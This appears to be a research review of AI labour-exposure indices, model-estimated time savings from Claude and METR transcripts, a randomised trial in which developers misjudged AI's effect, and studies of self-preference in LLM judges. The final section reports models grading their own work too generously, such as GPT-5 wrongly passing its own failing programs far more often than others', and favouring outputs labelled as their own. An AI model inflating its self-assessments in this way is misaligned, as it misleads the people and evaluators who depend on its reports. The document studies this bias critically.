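All four versions rank the feasible tasks better than GPT-4 did. Part of their advantage across all tasks comes from finer scores, since an average of seven ratings can take many values and a GPT-4 label can take only three. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded their scores to the same three values, the advantage across all tasks disappeared. The advantage among feasible tasks shrank but remained, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Performance is still modest, since even the best version in the table ranks the unused task above the used one in about a third of pairs.

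Fitting the index to Claude use was only a limited check on the models' ratings. About 92% of tasks score zero on Anthropic's measure, so the model with the lowest ratings fits best. That model, Alibaba's Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two of the other six received none. The researchers also gave unused tasks less weight if the models rated them as exposed, so the fit partly depends on the ratings it is supposed to correct. When they gave all tasks full weight, the number of workers above 0.5 fell from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

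### What the retrieved evidence changed

Adding context cut the average score by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311, and moved 30 million workers below the 0.5 threshold. The scores with context ranked tasks by Claude use no better than those without, and perhaps slightly worse. Across occupations, adding context raised the Pearson correlation with Claude use from 0.602 to 0.662 but hardly changed the rank correlation. Context therefore mainly changed how far apart the occupations' scores were, rather than their order.

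It isn't clear which part of the context lowered the scores. With context and fitting, court reporters score 0.21, compared with 0.96 in 2023, and general paediatricians score 0.05, compared with 0.48. These jobs depend on being present in real time, so the rule about the longest step could explain much of the drop even without the news articles. Mouchel and colleagues added or removed all three parts together, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the parts' effects.

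The same three researchers had been more confident in May 2026, when they argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that models without evidence tend to overestimate time savings. They reported that evidence brought scores closer to observed Claude use. But Claude use is so low for most tasks that almost any reduction in scores would bring them closer to it, even one that made them less accurate.

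The other support came from asking judges to choose between labels assigned with and without evidence. Two language models mostly preferred the label based on evidence. A majority of the five human judges also preferred it in 70.1% of 200 sampled cases, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as over 72%. The five were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately (0.36 on a chance-corrected scale).

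By November the researchers no longer accepted this kind of support. They disclosed another exercise, based on a June version of the index, in which three language models and four people chose between the new labels and those of the 2023 benchmark, but they declined to report the results as evidence. They had picked tasks on which their own label had a visible advantage. For the benchmark's label on each task, they had averaged and rounded the overall scores of the occupations that include the task, instead of using GPT-4's own label. The model judges, which dated from 2026 and used the same rubric, might also have chosen the new labels because they shared the raters' assumptions.

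The November paper doesn't retract the May results. The first two problems don't obviously apply to those results, but the third applies to the May paper's model judges. Those judges also read the written reasons for each label, and reasons that cite sources can look more convincing even when the label is wrong. Not using such preferences seems right, but it leaves the new index without any outside human check of its labels.

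The May paper makes a good case that evidence improves reliability. When the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, more than 20% of labels changed if the model had no evidence, compared with less than 1.6% if it did.

### How much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet

The new index differs most from the 2023 scores in the tasks that need further software or image capability (E2 and E3). GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in these categories, while the seven models with context put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also put more tasks than GPT-4 did in E1, where a chatbot alone is enough. Part of the difference comes from the rewritten rubric, which assumes a more capable chatbot that needs less added software.

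Which index counts more exposed workers therefore depends on *d*, the weight on E2 and E3 tasks. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight *d* | GPT-4, 2023 | Seven models with context | With context, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
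| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

At the usual weight of 0.5, someone using the fitted index could report that exposure is lower than researchers thought in 2023, but at 0.25, the same ratings would support reporting that it is higher. The weight also affects how closely the fitted index and the 2023 scores agree on the ranking of occupations. Their rank correlation is 0.92 at a weight of 0.5 but falls to 0.54 when only E1 tasks count.

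Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing an index report the results under several weights. Data can be used to find the weight that best matches current use, but not to settle which weight is right. In the British survey, workers' reported use of AI rose about a third as much with E2 and E3 exposure as with E1 exposure, averaged over eight of the nine raters. With ratings from the ninth, GLM 5.2, use rose more with E2 and E3 exposure than with E1 exposure. A weight of a third might suit a study of present use, but not a government planning for software that companies may build in the next five years.

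### Whose use the logs record

Even without the condition based on the 2023 scores, Claude's logs would cover only Claude's users, who are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer version and 52% in its enterprise version. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of the workforce but account for 0.7% of conversations. A low score for cooks may mean that AI cannot help them, or just that few cooks use Claude.

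Yin and Ogut repeated one employment analysis with conversations from different sources, keeping everything else the same, including the exposure rubric. Switching from consumer to enterprise conversations reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment in every release of the data. Within the consumer data alone, the estimated employment loss associated with higher exposure nearly doubled between the earliest and latest releases.

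They then corrected for the mix of occupations by dividing each occupation's score by

share of conversations ÷ share of employment

With the consumer figures above, that means dividing by about 9 for computer occupations and by 0.08 for food preparation. With Anthropic's data, the correction shrank the estimated effect by 93%, and the remaining effect was not distinguishable from zero. With data from Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the effect shrank by 42% and stayed significant.

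The correction also weakens one argument for Anthropic's measure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official US forecasts predict slower job growth in occupations where people use Claude more, but they found no such pattern with the 2023 scores alone. When Yin and Ogut corrected for who uses Claude, 45% of this association disappeared.

An index fitted to Claude use takes on the same bias. In the MIT data, the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% with the 2023 scores to 0.5% with the version that uses context and fitting. For the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34% to 38%. A retraining programme that relied on the fitted index would therefore direct more of its help to well-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version without fitting for measuring what AI can do.

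Use can also overstate exposure, because people may use AI for a task without finishing it in half the time. The fitted index puts 24% of the tasks that people use Claude for in the lowest category, E0. One of these tasks is interviewing people and keeping track of their answers, which all seven models rated E0. Claude can help write up the answers, but the interview takes as long as before, so the models' rating could be right even though people use Claude for the task.

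### Do the scores just measure cognitive work?

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) argues that popular exposure scores mostly reflect an old distinction between cognitive and manual work. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's 2023 scores correlate at 0.70 with an index of the cognitive abilities a job requires and at −0.83 with an index of manual abilities. They also correlate at 0.86 with the AI Occupational Exposure index, which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.83, between language-model exposure and the same index.

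Rai also found that exposed occupations pay more, but the relationship reverses among occupations with similar cognitive demands. A score based on the text of AI patents did not show this pattern and was almost unrelated to the other two scores. These differences don't make it a better measure of exposure to language models, and Rai notes that its validity is untested.

Language models work with text, so any valid measure of exposure to them should favour cognitive work. High correlations with cognitive ability therefore don't discredit the scores by themselves. The reversal for pay can also occur in valid scores. For example, a proofreader and a surgeon both need strong cognitive abilities, but the proofreader is more exposed and earns less. The objection is serious only if the scores do little more than separate cognitive work from other work.

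GPT-4's 2023 scores may do little more than separate desk work from physical work. They distinguish feasible from infeasible tasks, largely along that line, but are near chance at predicting AI use among the feasible ones. The newer ratings seem to contain more information. The British index predicted AI use even among workers in the same broad occupational group who used other digital tools to the same extent.

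The MIT index also performs better than this objection would suggest, although it needs a stricter test. About a sixth of the tasks that GPT-4 rated feasible are physical, according to GPT-5's classification for Microsoft's study, and the seven models are better than GPT-4 at recognising physical tasks. I calculate roughly that ranking all of these physical tasks last and the rest at random would give an AUC of at most about 0.59. The four versions of the index reach 0.64 to 0.67, so they must also distinguish between some desk tasks.

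Neither study controlled for cognitive ability directly. Adding Rai's index to the British comparison would be a simple way to find out how much of the remaining 15 points it explains.

### Comparing ratings with measured performance

Records of use can't establish what AI can do, because use also depends on who has access to AI and who tries it. A better test is to have AI systems attempt real work and see whether they succeed at the tasks with high exposure scores.

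The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real remote-work tasks from professional settings. Lund and colleagues report that the agents completed only 2.5% of the tasks acceptably when the index came out in 2025. That figure is for older systems, and it doesn't contradict high exposure scores, because an agent that cannot finish a project alone might still halve the time a person needs for it.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* has data better suited to the comparison, because its examples come from O*NET tasks that already have exposure scores. One could compare each task's 2023 exposure label with the share of AI outputs that workers found good enough. A fair test would also need a random sample of the tasks that GPT-4 excluded from the study.

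## Model estimates of the time AI saves

Having AI attempt a task shows whether it can do the task, but its economic effect also depends on how much time it saves its users. Anthropic and METR have used models to estimate these savings from logs of people working with AI, and Anthropic scales its estimates up to occupations and the whole economy.

Nobody did the same work both with and without AI, so the time it would have taken without AI is a guess. In its 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude guess both times. In one prompt, Anthropic asked how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge, context and tools would need. In another, it asked how many minutes the user had spent, including time reading, thinking, typing and carrying out Claude's suggestions elsewhere. Claude saw only the conversation, so it had to guess what the user did outside it.

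### How an error affects the result

Suppose someone drafts a memo with a chatbot, and Claude estimates that the work would take 90 minutes without AI and took 18 minutes with it. The estimated saving is 80%. If a professional would need only 45 minutes without AI, the saving is 60%. If the user also spent 30 minutes checking facts after closing the chat, the work took 48 minutes with AI, slightly longer than without it.

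| | Without AI | With AI | Saving | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates | 90 min | 18 min | 80% | 1.61 |
| Correct time without AI | 45 min | 18 min | 60% | 0.92 |
| Correct time without AI, plus checking | 45 min | 48 min | −7% | −0.06 |

The log gain is the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. Anthropic uses it to add up the gains from different tasks. Doubling the estimated time without AI adds 0.69 to the log gain, whatever the task.

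A task's contribution to national productivity is then:

contribution = log gain × task's share of the occupation's working time × occupation's share of national pay

If memos take up 10% of an occupation's time and the occupation earns 2% of national pay, Claude's estimates imply a contribution of 0.32%. If Claude had correctly estimated how long the memos take without AI, the contribution would be 0.18%. Anthropic adds up the contributions of all tasks and spreads the total over ten years, counting tasks missing from its sample as zero. Claude also estimates how workers divide their time between tasks, so most of the inputs other than pay and employment come from Claude.

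### Anthropic's results and how it checked them

Claude estimated that the tasks in the conversations would take 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted AI over ten years and the models did not improve, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate. Anthropic presents this as an exercise rather than a forecast. If the estimated savings are typically around 80% but Claude's times without AI are all double the true times, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0.

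The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In an extreme case, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, which left them little time to read the curriculum, let alone adapt it for a class.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see how long people spend checking or refining Claude's work after a conversation, and that this work may be worse than a professional's. Checking can take a long time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents write. Randomised trials have typically found time savings of 14% to 56%, which are smaller than Claude's estimates, and some have found none, though many of the trials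 tested older AI.

Anthropic reworded the prompt in the first of two checks on Claude's estimates and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations. The estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, which shows that they are consistent across wordings but doesn't establish that they are accurate.

The second check used 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a system that programmers use to track work. The records included the developers' time estimates and the time each task actually took. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, even though Claude saw only a title and description while the developers knew the code.

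Anthropic's conclusion that Claude is only slightly worse than developers applies just to ranking tasks by length. On a logarithmic scale, which also reflects how much longer one task is than another, estimates correlated with actual times at 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for developers. Claude's estimates thus account for about 21% of the variation in actual times, and the developers' for about 45%. Giving Claude ten examples with actual times raised its logarithmic correlation to 0.48 but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

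Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take, which makes AI's saving on them look larger than it is. It underestimated long tasks, but its estimates tended to be too high overall. The check covered only software work and only the time without AI, so it did not test Claude's estimates of how long users spent with AI or the savings calculated from the two times.

### Adding success rates

Because a wrong answer saves little time, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude judge whether it had succeeded as well as how long the work took. Claude judged 67% of a million chat conversations successful, and 49% of a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The researchers compared this kind of judgment with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describe the results as accurate in direction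 but not exact.

Claude estimated that the tasks in the chats take an average of 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it. The 3.1-hour average is more than twice the earlier study's 1.4 hours, probably in part because that study took the median for each type of task, which reduces the influence of very long conversations.

Multiplying each task's log gain by its success rate lowered the productivity estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for business use. This adjustment may still be too small, because it leaves out the time lost on failed attempts. In the memo example, a 67% success rate reduces the log gain from 1.61 to 1.08, equivalent to a 66% saving. But someone who spends 18 minutes on a failed attempt and then writes the memo unaided has lost 18 minutes. If this happens a third of the time, the memo takes about 48 minutes on average, a saving of only 47%.

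The estimate also depends on how easily workers can replace slow tasks with faster ones. A teacher who prepares lessons faster, for example, still spends the same time in the classroom. When Appel and colleagues assumed that such replacement was difficult, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or between 0.6 and 0.8 when they also included success rates.

The cutoff for including a task is a less obvious choice, but it matters even more. The researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points. They explain in a note that they chose the higher cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, and that it is close to the minimum share the earlier study's privacy rules allowed. This is a reasonable way to keep the two studies comparable,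 but getting 1.8 again therefore does not confirm the first estimate.

Later reports use Claude's judgments to compare groups of users. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful, or 3 to 4 points after accounting for differences such as the type of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but they may also write in ways that make success easier for Claude to recognise.

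Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) raises a similar possibility about managers, who may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. This study of about 400,000 coding sessions also used a stricter measure of success, requiring firm evidence such as passing tests or saved code. Claude judged that 77% of sessions by people it rated as novices at least partly succeeded, but only 15% met the stricter standard. Many of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving such evidence. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

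### METR's estimates from coding transcripts

METR's 2026 analysis measures the time people spent working with AI instead of guessing it. Seven METR staff supplied 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR counted the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, which excluded periods spent only reading the agent's work. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. METR told it to leave out failed attempts and time spent setting up the agent.

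By this method, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times faster on these tasks, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for optional work. In a sample from one staff member, work they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The gains also apply to only part of the day. Someone who is four times faster during four hours of coding, but no faster during four hours of meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, so they are 2.5 times faster overall.

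METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were higher. The logarithmic correlation between the two sets was 0.83, which METR compares favourably with the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test. But the 0.67 measures how well the developers' estimates matched recorded times, while the 0.83 measures how well GPT-5's matched other people's guesses, and nobody knows how long METR's staff would actually have taken without AI.

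Epoch AI has applied the method to proposed code changes instead of full transcripts, and warns that METR's check does not apply to Epoch's figures. In a test of 20 code changes, letting the model think for longer changed the median estimate by only 10%, but this tests only reliability.

### A trial in which people got the sign wrong

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured AI's effect directly. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own times. Most who used AI worked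 in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Both groups received detailed information about the study and could earn money for accurate predictions.

| Forecast or result | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
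| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers expected to need about 91 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 143. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is far from any of the forecasts. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

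Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think that the developers' familiarity with their projects, and the projects' size and complexity, contributed to the slowdown, so they caution against applying the result to other kinds of programming.

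The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and at 0.59 when they could not. They would therefore have done well on a test like the one Anthropic gave Claude, yet they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Both can happen because tasks vary in length far more than AI changes the length of any one task, so a rater can tell a ten-minute fix from a four-hour project without knowing whether AI speeds up either one.

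### What later METR work changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

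METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its results suggest. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to current AI, but the developers' mistaken forecasts still show a problem with checking a model's estimates against human opinion. A model that predicted a 24% saving would have matched the developers' forecast exactly, even though AI slowed them down.

People continue to report large gains. In a survey from early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question (METR, 2026). Respondents recalled a 1.3 times increase in value in March 2025, although the first trial measured a slowdown around then. Both results can be right, because the respondents' estimate was of value, not the time a fixed task takes. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of about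 9,700 Claude users, 86% reported gains in speed. These reports are consistent with models' estimates of large savings but only weakly confirm them, because people and models can both overlook the time it takes to check and correct AI's work.

METR suggests testing the transcript method against a randomised trial. Researchers could have a model estimate the time saved from transcripts of tasks done with AI, then compare its estimate with the measured difference in time between tasks done with and without AI. To make such trials workable again, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back the work they most want AI to do, but would be less like the work people choose for themselves.

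## Experiments on self-preference

In Anthropic's studies of time savings, Claude judged whether Claude had succeeded and how much time it had saved. A model may rate its own work too generously. Researchers call this self-preference, but the term covers three different behaviours. A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, which is good judgment. It may rate its answer higher than the quality warrants. Or it may favour anything that carries its name, including products it did not help make.

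Researchers need different experiments to test whether a model unfairly favors its own work and whether the name on the work affects its ratings. Suppose a model compares its own summaries with a rival's and picks its own 70% of the time. Its summaries may be better, so researchers need an independent standard of quality, such as people who don't know who wrote what, models from other companies, or tasks with checkable answers. If independent raters pick the model's summaries only 50% of the time, the 20-point difference may be bias. To test whether the name matters, researchers have to keep the text the same and change either the name on it or what the prompt says about which model is doing the rating.

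### Bias or poor judgment

Interest in self-preference grew with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). It had models compare news summaries, and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could strengthen both tendencies. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that a model may favour its own work because it writes in a style it regards as good, rather than because it recognises the work as its own.

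Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate bias from quality by having three models from other companies judge the same answers:

bias score = win rate a model gives its own answers − win rate the independent judges give them

Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, slightly underrated its own answers compared with independent judges. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, while the independent judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing just the two models' ratings would suggest that Qwen favours itself. The independent judges are imperfect too. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, and their overall win rate differed from the annotators' by 3 points, which is more than the bias that the study reports for several large models.

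Chen and colleagues found far more bias in small models than in large ones. The bias score was 41.7 points for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 and 2.1 for one 28 times its size. However, a small model may just be a poor judge. A model that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the independent judges give those answers 8%, the model's bias score is 42 points even though it has no preference for itself.

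Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline that deals with this problem. They took questions on which a model's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the model was to choose it over a better one. Then they replaced the model's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

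With this baseline, the smallest Qwen2.5 model showed no self-preference on general instructions. It chose its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers with a probability of 50.0%. The larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, still favoured their own answers by 9 and 12 points. This reverses the relationship with size that Chen and colleagues reported for the same instructions.

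Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries with a probability of 47% to 50%, compared with 67% to 70% for other models' weaker summaries. They seem to have overrated weak summaries in general, but their own less than others.

Across nine datasets and 16 models, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference that older methods had measured. This is probably an overestimate. The figure matches a plain average of the reductions in 50 combinations of model and dataset. About a third of these reductions exceeded 100%, because the model favoured other models' bad answers over its own, and they raise the average. Some large models kept a substantial bias. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for example, Llama-3.3-70B's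 preference for its own wrong answers fell from 65% to 23 points above the baseline.

Uncertainty also matters to anyone who relies on the ratings, because a judge that cannot recognise its own mistakes scores its own work too highly, whatever the reason. If uncertainty is the cause, hiding the author's name will not help, but using a more capable judge might.

### Grading one's own work against a rubric

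Many evaluations now ask a judge whether an answer meets each requirement on a list, rather than which of two answers is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write answers and grade each other's. In one part, the answers were programs and the requirements were 5,685 tests. The judges predicted whether the programs would pass, and the researchers measured how often they predicted a pass on a test the program had failed.

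| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it was the most accurate judge overall and hardly ever passed another model's faulty program. Its gap of 36 percentage points is easier to interpret and is still the largest in the table.

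GPT-5 also made fewer mistakes in its own programs, and those it did make may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. This is good evidence that difficult tests don't explain the whole effect, but two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. GPT-5 may also overlook its own bug because it repeats the reasoning that led to it, rather than because it favours its own work.

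The effect was much weaker on other tasks. For simple instructions such as "no commas", most of the 12 ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its 32 failures, too few to draw a conclusion. For medical conversations, where the standard was the majority vote of five models, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points, while the two Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with others'.

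Pombal and colleagues then tested three possible explanations. The first was length, since long answers are harder to check. For programs, the ratio across all judges rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.3 for the longest. It was 3.1 in the second-shortest quarter, so the bias isn't confined to very long answers. Length made only a small difference in medical conversations and had no clear effect for simple instructions.

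Familiarity did not seem to explain all of the bias. Models may favour text that they find easy to predict, but the nine freely downloadable judges still had a ratio of about 1.5 for programs among the most predictable quarter of answers. Self-recognition had the clearest link with bias. The ratio was 1.9 when these judges correctly identified a program as their own and 0.7 when they did not, though the difference was smaller for the other two tasks. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way if a judge is more likely to identify a program as its own when it rates the program as correct.

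Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) give familiarity a larger role in *Who Judges Matters*. They studied four families of older models, with no model judging its own answers, and compared how much support each family's answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers received 62% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54% on average from the other three. The judges saw the same answers, so quality can't explain this gap. The gap averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families, and it remained after they accounted for human judgments of quality.

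Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. The two studies are compatible, since they used different tasks and both found some bias that familiarity does not explain. But text from a judge's own family is nearly always more familiar to it, so neither study can cleanly separate family bias from familiarity. The judges were also unreliable, choosing a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

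### Telling a model that it is another model

Lehr and colleagues changed only the identity that the prompt gave to a model. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries.

Most of the experiments used word association. A model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had to put one of the names next to each word. When tested on their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired the good words with their own names and the bad words with their rivals' names in 87% to 98% of answers.

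The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through the API. It favoured its own name in 51% to 53% of answers, where chance is 50%. This is probably because the website adds a hidden instruction that begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Without that instruction, GPT-4o had no stable identity, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered that it was Claude 2.0.

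This accident made a proper experiment possible. GPT-4o favoured its own name in 91% to 94% of answers when a line added to the prompt said that it was ChatGPT, but in less than 1% when the line said that it was Gemini or Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, though its preference for its own name fell only to 56% when the prompt said that it was ChatGPT. The assigned identity also changed how models rated the companies behind them and, less strongly, the companies' chief executives. The effect even appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers had made up.

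Word association is very different from rating technology, so Lehr and colleagues also asked models for advice on three realistic decisions. One was about a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. The other two were about security software and a medical chatbot, each running on a particular model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each option on seven-point scales, with 240 queries per condition. The table shows some of the average ratings for the two products.

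| Rater | Product | Identity in the prompt | GPT version | Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| GPT-4o | Security software | Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security software | Gemini | 5.79 | 5.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.70 |
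| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | Gemini | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | ChatGPT | 3.97 | 3.64 |

In 20 of 24 tests, the option that matched the assigned identity scored significantly higher. All four exceptions occurred when Gemini rated a product under its true identity. Even then, it rated the Gemini version more favourably, relative to the other version, than it did when the prompt gave it a rival's identity.

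The differences were small, under a quarter of a point in 19 of the 24 tests and 0.55 at most. Lehr and colleagues argue that the differences are still large in statistical terms, because the models' answers varied little. If a rating of each option is picked at random, the option that matches the identity is rated higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. A bias of this size could easily decide a choice between two similar products, but is unlikely to make a model recommend a much worse one.

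When the researchers repeated half of the comparisons with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%. They take this as evidence that the models were not just playing a role, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a model could play ChatGPT and an impartial adviser at the same time. A better argument is that both models also linked words like "me" and "myself" with good words when the prompt assigned no identity. The ratings shift whether or not the models are playing a role.

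### Labels and newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) comes closest to a replication on newer models. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To rule out differences in writing style, it had each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements instead of writing. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7.

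Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. Most of this difference was deserved, since the models with the largest gaps tended to be those whose selections other judges also liked. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

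The bias returned when the prompt said whose selection the model was rating. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model". The selection's true source made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those attributed to another model. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

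Because these labels named no model, reputation can't explain the effect. Reputation may matter when a label names a model. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, swapped the names on 30 blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Posts labelled "Claude" did better with all three judges, and posts labelled "Gemini" did worse, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels but 11% of the time when they carried its name. With ten posts per model, the exact figures mean little, but Gemini clearly wasn't showing simple self-preference when it marked down posts with its own name.

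Labels don't sway models on every task. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models judged comments that contained logical fallacies. Labels saying whether a human or an AI had written a comment influenced the people more than the models. But these labels referred to AI in general, not to the model doing the judging.

Newer models may also be less prone to the bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude rates a transcript higher when the prompt says that Claude wrote it. The effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also tested 16 models for self-preference with Bloom, its automated testing tool. Claude Opus 4.1 judged whether each model had shown the bias, so the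 result depends on a judge that could have the same bias.

### Ways to reduce self-preference

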